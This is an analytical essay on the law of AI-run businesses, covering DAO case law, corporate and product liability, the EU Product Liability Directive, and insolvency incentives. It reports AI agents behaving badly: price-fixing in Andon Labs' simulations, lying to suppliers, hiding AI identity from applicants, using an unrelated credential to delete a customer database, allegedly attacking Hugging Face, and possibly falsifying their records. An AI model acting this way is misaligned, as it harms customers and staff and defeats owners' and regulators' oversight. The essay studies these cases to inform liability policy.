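People are better off with a company they can sue than with an anonymous program, but a lawsuit gets them little if the company has no money or insurance. Teaching an agent the law also doesn't guarantee that it will comply. Claude Opus 5 fixed prices in Andon Labs' simulation despite knowing the law against it. The insurance argument is more convincing, at least for businesses whose customers or landlords ask for proof of insurance.

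Nay now has a commercial interest in the question, as the founder of Norm Ai, which leads the industry partnership behind Delaware's draft. The 2026 article describes the essay's legal claim fairly cautiously, saying that nothing in several states' laws "clearly prevents" an agent from running a company alone. That is easier to defend than Bayern's claim that the law already allows it.

### Banks, owners and signatures

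Even a valid LLC needs a bank account for most kinds of business. LoPucki describes an experiment, published in 2011, in which the political scientist J.C. Sharman emailed 54 company-formation firms in 22 countries. He posed as an international consultant and offered no certified proof of identity. Seventeen firms were willing to form a company for him anyway. One company he obtained, a Nevada corporation, opened an account at one of the five largest US banks after Sharman sent a scan of his driving licence showing an old address.

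Banks have become stricter since then, because a US Treasury rule that took effect in May 2018 required them to identify at least one human who controls each new business customer. This is a serious obstacle for an AI that tries to open an account by itself. It matters less for Bayern's plan, because the founder could open the account and then leave, and the bank might not find out until it next checked its records. Gervais and Nay suggest that an AI-run LLC could do business in digital currencies instead. That might suit a firm selling computer storage, but a shop's landlord and staff would probably want ordinary money.

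Governments have also tried to collect the names of companies' beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them. LoPucki thought this reform had little chance in the United States and cited an estimate that one such bill had a 1% chance of passing. Congress did pass a similar law in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the anonymity he worried about has largely survived. Britain, by contrast, has required new company directors to verify their identity since November 2025. An AI can't pass that check, but a human nominee can pass it and serve as director in the AI's place.

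Signatures are probably the easiest barrier to overcome. Bayern points out that online shops already use software to accept orders, and US law on electronic contracts recognises agreements that programs make without human review. Large transactions are harder because the other side often wants a lawyer's written opinion that the company has properly approved the deal. In LoPucki's pair of corporations, the subsidiary could show the lawyer its parent's written consent. But the parent has no shareholders, so it couldn't make any deal that needs their approval. If a document needs a notary, the company can authorise a human to sign it.

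These checks make it hard for an AI to set up a business without help, but they do much less to stop a founder from setting one up for it or a person from signing the documents for a fee.

### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho banned legal personhood for AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws don't mention who or what may manage a company, so a café owner in Idaho could still let an AI agent run the business.

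Missouri legislators proposed a much broader bill for 2026. House Bill 1746, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, would deny AI systems personhood and the ability to own property. It would also bar them from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any company and void any such appointment. Owners would have to supervise AI systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety.

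That bill doesn't appear to have become law. In February, a committee voted ten to none to approve another House bill with the same title, number 1769, but BillTrack50 (2026) had recorded no further progress by June. Missouri's regular session ends in May, so the proposal probably lapsed. Ohio legislators introduced a similar bill in 2025 that would keep AI systems out of company management.

The Missouri text has a gap for ownerless firms. It makes an AI system's owner or user responsible for harm the system causes, but it counts any company that controls or operates the system as an owner. If one of Bayern's LLCs owned the software that ran it, the LLC itself would be the responsible owner. The ban on AI managers might still prohibit the arrangement, but an LLC registered in Delaware could argue under the internal affairs doctrine that Delaware law governs who may manage it. LoPucki notes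 that Delaware's highest court considers the doctrine a constitutional requirement, which would make it difficult for Missouri to win in Delaware's courts.

For companies with human owners, much would depend on how judges read the words "similar role". If the words cover only formal positions, an owner could name herself as manager and let an agent make every decision. If they cover anything that does a manager's work, a shop like Andon Market would probably be illegal. A court would then have to decide who was really in charge. Andon Labs could cite the dismissal it reviewed and carried out, and its opponents could cite the dozens of decisions a day that Luna makes mostly without human input.

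## What decentralized autonomous organizations have shown

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) keeps its money and some of its rules in programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain. DAOs have handled large sums this way since 2016. But in most of them, people still make the decisions by voting, and the software only carries out the result. DAOs therefore provide good evidence about how well software can carry out an organization's decisions, but little about how well it can make them.

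### How a DAO works

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) runs on programs called smart contracts, although many aren't contracts in the legal sense. One of them holds the DAO's funds and releases money only when a transaction meets the conditions in its code. The DAO also issues tradable tokens, which usually carry one vote each.

A token holder submits a proposal, such as paying a developer $50,000, often with the code that would carry it out. The other holders then have several days to vote. If holders vote with enough tokens and a majority is in favor, the code runs and transfers the money. A human treasurer who received a strange instruction could ask whether the members meant it, but a smart contract cannot.

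Some smart contracts are mutable, meaning whoever holds a special key or wins a vote can change them. Others are immutable, and nobody can change or remove them. Developers can make a mutable contract immutable, but they can't reverse that step.

### The DAO of 2016

In the spring of 2016, an organisation called The DAO sold tokens to the public for four weeks. It raised about 12 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. This was about 15% of all ether in existence and was worth roughly $150 million at the time. A German start-up, Slock.it, had written the code for the organisation, which was essentially an investment fund whose token holders voted on which projects to finance.

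Members who disagreed with the majority could leave and take their share of the ether to a new "child DAO". The withdrawal code was flawed because it sent the ether before reducing the member's balance. For example, a member with 100 ether could collect it with a program that requested another withdrawal as soon as each payment arrived. The DAO's record would still show a balance of 100, so it would pay again. If her program collected 30 payments before The DAO updated the balance, she would leave with 3,000 ether.

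On 17 June, someone used this flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. Programmers had publicly discussed this type of bug earlier that month, and Slock.it had assured members that their funds were safe. The attacker may not have broken the rules, since The DAO's terms gave its code priority over any description in words.

The child DAO's rules locked the stolen ether for about four weeks, which gave people time to respond. Ethereum's developers first planned to block transfers of the ether, but dropped the idea after researchers found that it would expose the network to attack. They then proposed changing the ledger. In an informal poll weighted by ether holdings, 87% of the vote supported the change, though the votes represented only about 5% of all ether.

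On 20 July, most of the people running Ethereum's computers switched to software that moved The DAO's ether into a new contract, where token holders could reclaim it. The theft remained in the transaction history. A minority refused to switch and kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the ether.

The people running Ethereum's computers could stop The DAO's code, but they don't always intervene when something goes wrong. In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled a program that hundreds of Ethereum wallets relied on, which froze more than 500,000 ether, worth about $150 million. A poll the next year went against a rescue, and the ether stayed frozen. The DAO had so many investors that a large part of the Ethereum community wanted its money back. A smaller organisation probably couldn't count on the same help.

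### Takeovers and low turnout

An attacker can exploit a decentralized autonomous organization without a bug in its code if winning a vote is cheap enough. Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to stay at $1, gave people votes in proportion to their deposits. Under its emergency rule, a proposal with two-thirds of the vote could take effect after one day.

On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted one proposal to send themselves Beanstalk's assets and another to donate $250,000 to Ukraine, and nobody stopped either one. The next day, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within one transaction. They deposited the money, gained more than two-thirds of the votes, approved the transfer, collected the assets and repaid the loans, all within seconds. The lenders needed no collateral because the blockchain would have cancelled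 the whole transaction if any step had failed.

Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The attacker kept a little under $80 million, mainly because much of the rest was in Beanstalk's own currency, which collapsed. When the project reopened that August, its developers had replaced the voting program with a small group of people who held the keys and carried out the members' decisions.

A DAO can block this particular trick by counting only tokens held before a proposal appeared. The lending platform Compound already had this safeguard in July 2024, when a group led by a trader known as Humpy proposed moving 499,000 of Compound's tokens, worth about $24 million, into a fund linked to the group. The proposal still passed, by 682,191 votes to 633,636. The group backed down only after other members protested and negotiated a compromise.

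Only about 13% of Compound's 10 million tokens were cast in that vote, and less than 7% was enough to win it. Turnout was also low at Tornado Cash, a service for making cryptocurrency payments harder to trace. Judge Willett (2024) notes in *Van Loon v. TREA* that holders of its tokens had to lock them in a contract before they could vote, and that most never did.

A few holders also control most of the votes. The analytics company Chainalysis found in 2022 that, across ten large DAOs, fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. Such figures are based on blockchain addresses rather than people, so they can overstate or understate concentration. An exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers at one address, while a single investor may use dozens. Still, the evidence points fairly clearly to concentrated voting power, which makes the word "decentralized" seem overstated. Small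 shareholders in ordinary companies often don't vote either, but those companies have directors who can reject a bad proposal between meetings.

### Who is liable when a DAO breaks the law

Two of the three main American cases concern Ooki DAO. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner used an LLC to run bZx, a platform where people could bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 they handed the platform to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, and dissolved the company. Kistner said publicly that when regulators asked them to comply, they could do nothing, "because we've given it all to the community".

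The CFTC, the US futures regulator, sued the DAO in September 2022 for running an unregistered trading platform and delivered the court papers through a help chat on the DAO's website. The DAO never responded. In his *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which counts as a "person" under the commodities law. Its members controlled the platform because they could vote to update the code, suspend trading or redirect funds.

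The *Judgment* (2023) against the DAO imposed a penalty of $643,542 and a permanent trading ban. It also ordered American web hosts with notice of the ruling to take down the DAO's trading pages, so the court could act without finding any members. But the judge had to assume that the CFTC's allegations were true because nobody contested them for the DAO, which makes the ruling weaker than one that followed a trial.

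The ruling names no individual who must pay, as Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* points out. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* describes the CFTC's theory that people join the association when they vote their tokens. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* notes that the court left unclear whether voting tokens is the only test of membership.

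The other bZx case began with a theft in November 2021, when a developer opened an infected Word document and a hacker obtained his private key. The key gave access to all the funds on two of the three blockchains that bZx used, and the hacker took about $55 million. The DAO voted to compensate the victims partly with "debt tokens" that it would gradually buy back. The victims say the buyback would take thousands of years. Nineteen of them, who had lost a total of $1.7 million, sued for negligence.

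In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California allowed most of the case to proceed. In California, people who run a business together for profit form a general partnership, even by accident, unless they register another kind of organisation. The token holders could propose and vote on decisions and pay themselves from the treasury, much as a company pays dividends. The defendants objected that treating the DAO as a partnership would make every holder personally liable without limit. The judge rejected this objection because the founders had chosen not to register a company with limited liability and had apparently hoped to escape regulation.

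Each partner in a general partnership can be liable for the whole debt. Someone with $100 of bZx tokens could in theory owe $55 million and then have to seek the other holders' shares from them, though plaintiffs would normally pursue whoever has the most money. The court said that anyone who held a token was a partner, but only when it decided that the victims had a plausible case. No court appears to have made an ordinary token holder pay for the theft.

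The third case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, tests the argument that software alone is in charge. Andrew Samuels lost money on tokens of Lido, a service that pools customers' ether to earn rewards, and argued that Lido should have registered them as securities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025), a company called Dolphin appeared on Lido's behalf and argued that Lido was "just autonomous software that runs without human management".

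In November 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that argument at the same early stage as in the bZx case. Samuels had alleged that Lido had more than 70 employees and that three venture capital firms had helped to manage it, according to Dynamis LLP's *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. The lawsuit also said that founders held 64% of the tokens, according to Temitope's *US Court Declares Lido DAO Members Legally Accountable Partnership Rules*. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* explains that the judge found such allegations sufficient to treat Lido as an organisation run by people. He let the claims against those three firms proceed but dismissed those against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels hadn't alleged that it took part in governance.

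According to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the case could still fail. There seems to be no final decision on whether the firms owe Samuels anything.

The rulings suggest different tests for who is responsible. Holding a token was enough in the bZx case, but Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) explains that the Lido ruling relied mainly on the firms' meaningful participation. According to ForkLog, Miles Jennings, a lawyer at the venture firm a16z Crypto, warned that even a forum post might now make someone liable. His firm's parent was one of the defendants, so he had an interest in the outcome, and the ruling dealt with much more than forum posts. But his worry has some basis. If voting creates liability and silence doesn't, a cautious holder will stay silent, and turnout is already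 very low.

### Tornado Cash and code that nobody can alter

Tornado Cash began in 2019 as a set of smart contracts that pool many users' deposits. Each user can withdraw the same amount to a new address, which hides the link between the deposit and the withdrawal. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in a ceremony that removed the developers' control over the pools. After that, nobody could change the pools or switch them off. A DAO set up later could vote on new projects and optional features, but not on the pools.

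The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in November 2024. The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally exclude others. Since nobody can stop anyone from using Tornado Cash's immutable pools, the court concluded that they aren't property and the Treasury can't block them.

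According to the opinion, the sanctions never stopped the Tornado Cash pools, which kept running for anyone with an internet connection, including the North Koreans. The sanctions mostly deterred people who wanted to obey the law, such as a plaintiff who had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers.

The ruling is narrow. It interprets one sanctions law, which the judges suggested Congress could update, and doesn't decide whether the DAO counts as an entity the government can sanction. A U.S. Department of the Treasury *Notice* (2025) confirms that the department took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025. According to Mondaq's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, the Treasury called this a use of its own discretion, and the plaintiffs feared that it wanted to keep the option of sanctioning the service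 again.

Prosecutors have charged the developers instead. In 2025, a jury convicted co-founder Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reports that the jurors couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions. The judge has set a retrial on those charges for 26 April 2027, and Storm's request for an acquittal was still pending when The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) appeared.

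Charging a developer can discourage others from releasing similar code, but it doesn't stop code that is already running. It also works only if the authorities can arrest the developer. Another founder, Roman Semenov, faces US charges too but has not been tried.

### Laws written for DAOs

A DAO could avoid most of the partnership problem by registering as a company, and a few governments have created special legal forms for DAOs. JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* mentions laws in Wyoming and Utah. The table compares Wyoming's two forms with the one in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country that sells company registrations to foreigners.

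| Form | Purpose | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming DAO LLC (2021) | Profit or nonprofit | Under the original law, a DAO managed by an algorithm had to have smart contracts that people could update |
| Wyoming nonprofit association (2024) | Nonprofit, though it may run a business | At least 100 members, and no distribution of profits to them |
| Marshall Islands DAO LLC (2022) | Profit or nonprofit | A local registered agent, and identity checks on people with large voting shares |

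All three protect members from the organisation's debts. Wyoming's original condition on algorithmic management is the most relevant to AI-run firms, because it allowed software to manage a DAO only if the software could be changed. The Tornado Cash pools could not have met this condition. The 2021 law also dissolved any DAO that had approved no proposals and taken no action for a year. That rule would remove an abandoned organisation, but not a program that kept trading after its members had lost interest.

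These forms seem to cover only a small share of the thousands of DAOs in existence, though nobody publishes a complete count. Wyoming's nonprofit associations are especially hard to count because they can form without registering with the state. The most prominent DAO to adopt the nonprofit form is Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange, whose token holders voted for it in 2025. The form bans distributing profits, so it is a poor fit for anyone who wants an ordinary return on an investment. Many founders have also avoided registration on purpose, as Kistner's remark suggests, and a new legal form won't attract people who want to stay out of the law's reach.

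Argentina's President Milei cites the bZx ruling as a reason to offer limited liability to firms that run themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*.

### What carries over to AI-run firms

The partnership rule applies directly to AI-run firms. If two friends in California set an agent to work selling mugs, share the profits and never register a company, they are probably partners, each liable for all of the firm's debts, even if the agent made every decision. But the rule is easy to avoid, since registering an LLC is cheap, and it doesn't cover a firm without owners, where a court would find no partners. Lido lost its argument about autonomous software because it allegedly had employees and investors. A firm with neither would have a much stronger basis for the same argument, and no court has yet had to rule on it.

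Immutability would protect an AI-run firm less than it protects the Tornado Cash pools, which are small programs that every computer in the Ethereum network can run. A large language model is far too big to run that way, so the firm needs someone's servers, and whoever operates them can switch the firm off. A shop also has a lease, a bank account and a stockroom, which are clearly property that a court can freeze. An agent could keep its savings in an immutable contract, though, where they would be much harder to seize.

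The DAO and Beanstalk failed partly because their software followed its rules literally. An AI agent might have noticed that a proposal to hand all of Beanstalk's assets to a stranger made no sense, just as Vendo rejected a forged letter. But people can't read a language model the way they can read a smart contract before trusting it with money. Customers can also talk an agent into a bad deal, as they did with Claudius, but they can't do that to an ordinary smart contract.

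In the Compound DAO, votes representing less than 7% of the tokens were enough to pass a $24 million proposal. AI agents could read and vote on every proposal. If they held that share in a similar DAO and always voted together, they could win most votes while people still owned more than 90% of the tokens.

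## Who pays when an AI-run company causes harm

Suppose an AI agent running a shop orders electric kettles from a cheap overseas supplier without checking that they are safe, and one catches fire in a customer's home. The customer could sue the company, its owner, whoever set up the agent, or the developer of the model it runs on. The case against the company is usually the easiest to prove, but the company may have very little money.

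### The company

The company can't avoid the claim by arguing that no human approved the order. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or read its terms. Otherwise a company could let software trade for it, keep the good deals and disown the rest. The shop therefore owes the supplier for the kettles and has a contract with the customer. Sales by US shops normally carry an implied promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use, so the customer could sue for breach of contract without proving that anyone was careless.

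Companies have also had little success in blaming software for what it tells customers. Air Canada's chatbot told a man travelling after a death in his family that he could apply for a discount after the trip, which the airline didn't allow. Vonk (2026), in *When your agent promises something that is not true*, recounts that the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and its rulings don't bind other courts, so Vonk is too confident that the case settles the matter. Lawyers elsewhere still take the case seriously, including Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers all making businesses pay for answers that chatbots invent.

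Agency law, which governs people who act for others, is less clear. A principal is normally liable only for acts within the agent's actual authority (what the principal told it to do) or apparent authority (what the principal led outsiders to believe it could do). Buying stock is within a shop manager's authority. But Hadfield and Koh expect owners to give agents increasingly general instructions, such as "make $1 million", and it is hard to say what falls outside such an instruction. A court could avoid the problem by treating the agent as a tool, so that everything it does is the company's own act. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, seems to lean this way. He refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026).

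The customer's strongest claim is probably product liability. In most US states, a business that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the product causes, even if the business was careful. She would have to prove that the kettle was already defective when the shop sold it and that the defect caused the fire. Some states excuse a shop that only resold the product, as long as the manufacturer can pay. To hold the shop liable there, she would have to prove negligence, meaning that the shop owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result.

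Negligence is fairly easy to apply to the kettles, since a careful human shopkeeper would have asked for a safety certificate. It is harder to apply when no reasonable precaution would have prevented what an agent did. Under negligence law, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, so Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for such cases. But Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns that jurors may see an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence that the company's safeguards were inadequate.

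### The owner

Limited liability normally protects the owner's personal savings. To get past that protection in the United States, which is called piercing the corporate veil, the customer would usually have to show that the owner and the company were not really separate, and that treating them as separate would lead to fraud or injustice. Typical evidence is that the owner pays personal bills from the company's account, keeps no proper records, or leaves the company with far too little money for its business.

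Courts rarely hold owners personally liable for a company's debts (known as piercing the corporate veil) just because the company has too little money. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man hit by a New York taxi sued the owner of ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that splitting up the business did not make the owner personally liable. An owner could just as easily put each product line an agent runs in its own company. An agent might also make the veil harder to pierce, because it can keep tidy records and the owner never needs to touch the company's money.

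The customer doesn't need to pierce the veil if the owner herself was negligent, because limited liability doesn't protect owners from liability for their own wrongs. The owner might have told the agent to do whatever it takes to make money, or ignored a complaint about an earlier kettle. But this rule gives owners a reason to stay ignorant, much as DAO token holders may be safer if they never vote. A court could remove that reason by treating a failure to supervise an agent as negligence.

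### The deployer and the developer

The deployer is whoever chose the model, wrote its prompt and connected it to a bank account. This may be the owner, the company or a contractor. The usual claim against a deployer is negligence, for giving the agent too much access or too few checks. Brinsa describes an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, that had a problem with its login credentials in April 2026. The agent found a key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the customer database. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, inside Cursor, another company's coding tool. Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on the people who wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. Much of it would then fall on PocketOS, even though PocketOS was also the company harmed.

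The model's developer is the hardest defendant to hold liable. The customer would have to show that the model was defective or that the developer was careless, and that this caused the fire. The developer could blame the kettle's manufacturer, the owner's prompt or the missing safety check. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold anyone liable for harm that they could not foresee or control. But the defence that harm was unforeseeable gets weaker as evidence accumulates. After Andon Labs' published tests, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent lying to a supplier.

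California's attorney general has sued the developer OpenAI after 700 of its AI agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). OpenAI was running the agents itself, so the case may reveal little about a developer's liability for what a customer's agent does. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question of who is liable to consumers "wide open". Developers' liability is that unsettled, but the liability of companies that use the agents is less so.

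### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European customers will soon have a stronger claim. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even without proof that they were careless. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and applies to products newly put on the market from 9 December 2026.

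If the shop imported the kettles from outside the EU, it would be liable as the importer, alongside the manufacturer. If it bought them from a European wholesaler, it would be liable only if no responsible business in the EU could be identified and the shop failed to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the customer's request. An agent that loses track of its orders, as Vendo did, could therefore make its company liable by failing to find the supplier's invoice in time.

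The customer could also argue that the agent itself was defective. She would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence once her claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.
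- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour.

The manufacturer still has a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for AI models, because their faults are often discovered only after release.

Manufacturers include any business that sells an agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, thinks a business that only uses AI internally is not a manufacturer. That is probably right for a business that subscribes to someone else's agent, but the directive's definition also covers anyone who develops a product for their own use. A company like Andon Labs, which built the agent that runs its Stockholm café, might therefore be a manufacturer.

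Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use purely for work, or damage to data that they don't use for work at all. PocketOS could not use it to claim for its database. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as a refund that an agent promised and never paid. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they would bear any losses if they gave an agent their login details.

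EU countries must also write the directive into their own law. Januschewsky reports that Germany published its law in October, while Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Until Austria acts, an injured customer there may have to rely on the older rules, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over carelessness, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, three years after proposing it. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which people would call "cheap, dangerous junk". Arba Kokalari,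 from the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act already provided a full set of rules.

The new directive already covers products that explode, so the charger is a weak example. Van Sparrentak's argument about testing is stronger, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also raises the issue. Manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that they never put the product on the market or into service, so the directive might not cover an agent that escapes during a test.

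### The judgment-proof problem

A victim who wins a lawsuit gets little if the defendant can't pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that limited assets also make accidents more likely, because a firm will ignore the part of any harm that exceeds its assets.

Suppose testing the shop's kettles would cost $20,000 and cut the chance of a $1 million fire from 5% to 1%. The expected harm would fall from $50,000 to $10,000, a saving of $40,000, so the test is well worth its cost. But if the shop has only $50,000, that is the most it can pay after a fire. Testing would cut its own expected loss from $2,500 to $500, a saving of only $2,000, so a shop that cares only about money won't pay for the test.

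In Shavell's model, a firm under strict liability chooses the precaution that minimises:

Cost of the precaution + chance of harm × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

Testing cuts the chance of harm by four percentage points, so it saves the firm money on average when 4% of its assets exceeds the $20,000 cost of testing, which means assets above $500,000. Under a negligence rule, the firm owes nothing if it tests, so testing saves it 5% of its assets on average and is worth the cost when assets exceed $400,000.

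| Firm's assets | Saving from testing under strict liability | Saving from testing under negligence | Does the firm test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $2,000 | $2,500 | No |
| $450,000 | $18,000 | $22,500 | Only under negligence |
| $600,000 | $24,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| $1 million | $40,000 | $50,000 | Yes |

Shavell treats care as effort rather than spending. If the test costs cash, the victim can no longer claim that money, which lowers the strict-liability threshold slightly, to $495,000. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money, though negligence still does better in this example.

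Firms with few assets also have an incentive to enter businesses they should stay out of. Selling untested kettles would cause $50,000 of expected harm, but the shop expects to lose only $2,500, so it will sell them for any profit above that.

Companies run by people can also cause more harm than they can pay for, but AI-run firms seem especially prone to this, since they can rent their software and may need few employees or buildings. Neither Andon Market nor the Stockholm café had enough money left to pay for a serious fire, and the rest would have gone unpaid unless insurance or Andon Labs covered it.

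### What deters an AI-run firm

Human managers often take precautions that the arithmetic above doesn't justify, because they fear prosecution or would feel guilty about a fire. An AI can't go to prison, but the historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks it is still vulnerable to bankruptcy, according to Trowers & Hamlins' summary of his argument. That may overstate the deterrent, because an agent has no savings of its own, and bankruptcy deters it only if its goal or training makes it try to avoid going bankrupt.

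A fine can deter an agent if the agent considers the risk beforehand, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Andon Labs' simulation when it considered whether anyone would report its price-fixing. Imposing a fine doesn't change the model, so the agent will behave differently afterward only if its notes record the fine and it reads them, or if the owner changes its prompt. An owner who has already withdrawn the profits may not bother to change the prompt.

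Fines that depend on a company's size can be too small to deter small companies. Since August, EU law has required businesses to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Vonk puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global turnover, and says smaller companies face the lower of the two. A firm with €50,000 in yearly sales would face at most €1,500. An agent that hid its identity from job applicants, as Luna did in San Francisco, might reasonably conclude that hiring a good employee was worth more than avoiding the fine.

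A different problem with large penalties is that an agent facing insolvency might hide assets or take a reckless gamble, as human managers sometimes do. Harari cites experiments by Palisade Research in which AI models that were losing a competitive task similarly exploited the environment they were working in.

Reputation could partly replace shame. Hadfield and Koh discuss keeping records of agents' past conduct so that future trading partners can avoid the bad ones. A dishonest agent would then lose business even if it felt no shame. But they warn that agents might erase or falsify their records, and an owner could start again with a new company.

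### Criminal intent

Most serious crimes require intent or knowledge, and courts usually judge a company's intent by that of its people. In the United States, a company can be guilty if an employee commits a crime as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English courts have traditionally looked for a senior person who was the company's "directing mind". If an AI agent alone decided to sell kettles despite having evidence that they were dangerous, prosecutors might find no person whose intent or knowledge could be attributed to the company.

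Lawmakers could let courts treat the agent's records as evidence of what the company knew and intended. If the agent had noted a failed safety test and a plan to sell the stock before anyone complained, its notes would be as damning as a manager's memo. Delaware's draft bill includes a clause on intent. The main weakness of relying on an agent's records is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. Companies might also respond by keeping fewer records.

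Prosecutors can already charge a person who deliberately uses an AI agent to commit a crime, just as they can charge an adult who sends a child to steal. It is much harder to convict an owner who told the agent to make money and then ignored how it did so. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors must show that the owner believed a crime was very likely and took steps to avoid finding out.

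Some safety offences need no proof of intent, so they would apply to an AI-run firm without any change in the law. But the usual punishment for a company is a fine, and a firm with only $50,000 can't pay a larger one.

### Remedies and their cost to honest firms

**Minimum capital.** A rule that every kettle seller must hold more than $500,000 would make testing worthwhile for all of them. It would also have kept out Andon Market, which opened with much less, even if its agent was careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm, because a firm that can pay for nearly all the harm already has nearly the right incentives. The rule would have to stop owners from withdrawing the money later. Delaware's draft bill includes a capital clause, although Shavell noted in his earlier paper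 that the state set no minimum for ordinary corporations.

Few poor firms buy full insurance voluntarily, because most of the premium would pay for harm they could never have covered themselves. If the law required $1 million of cover, a fair premium would be $50,000 for a shop selling untested kettles and $10,000 for one selling tested kettles. A $20,000 test would therefore save the shop $40,000 in premiums. An honest shop would pay $30,000 in total, which equals the cost of the test plus the remaining expected harm. But it would have to find the money before selling any kettles, so a worthwhile business could still fail to open.

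Insurance gives shops a financial reason to take precautions, such as testing, only if the insurer can check for them. Otherwise, every shop pays the same $50,000 premium. An insurer can easily check a kettle's safety certificate, but an agent's judgment is harder to check because its owner can change the prompt or model overnight. Insurers could test agents in a simulation and require notice of any change. They would also need to limit how many customers use the same model, because one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

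**Owner liability.** If owners had to pay whatever their company couldn't, an owner with $600,000 in savings would want the kettles tested. Shavell explains in his earlier paper that this reduces risk only if the owner has money at stake and can control the firm. Hadfield and Koh doubt that users will be able to control their agents reliably. The rule would be especially harsh on an honest investor with a 2% stake, who could lose her home because of a kettle she knew nothing about. Limiting the rule to people who control the company would be fairer, but owners could avoid liability by putting another company between themselves and the firm, and if a firm had no owners, there would be nobody to pay.

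One option is to make the developer of the AI agents liable. A large developer can afford to compensate victims, and it can correct a fault for all its customers at once. But it may not know what each shop sells. If it charged every shop the same amount to cover expected claims, a shop selling greeting cards would subsidise one selling kettles. The developer might instead stop its agents from buying anything risky, including products that careful shops sell safely. Some models would also be exempt, because the EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't cover free, open-source software supplied outside a business. Small developers may not have enough money to pay claims.

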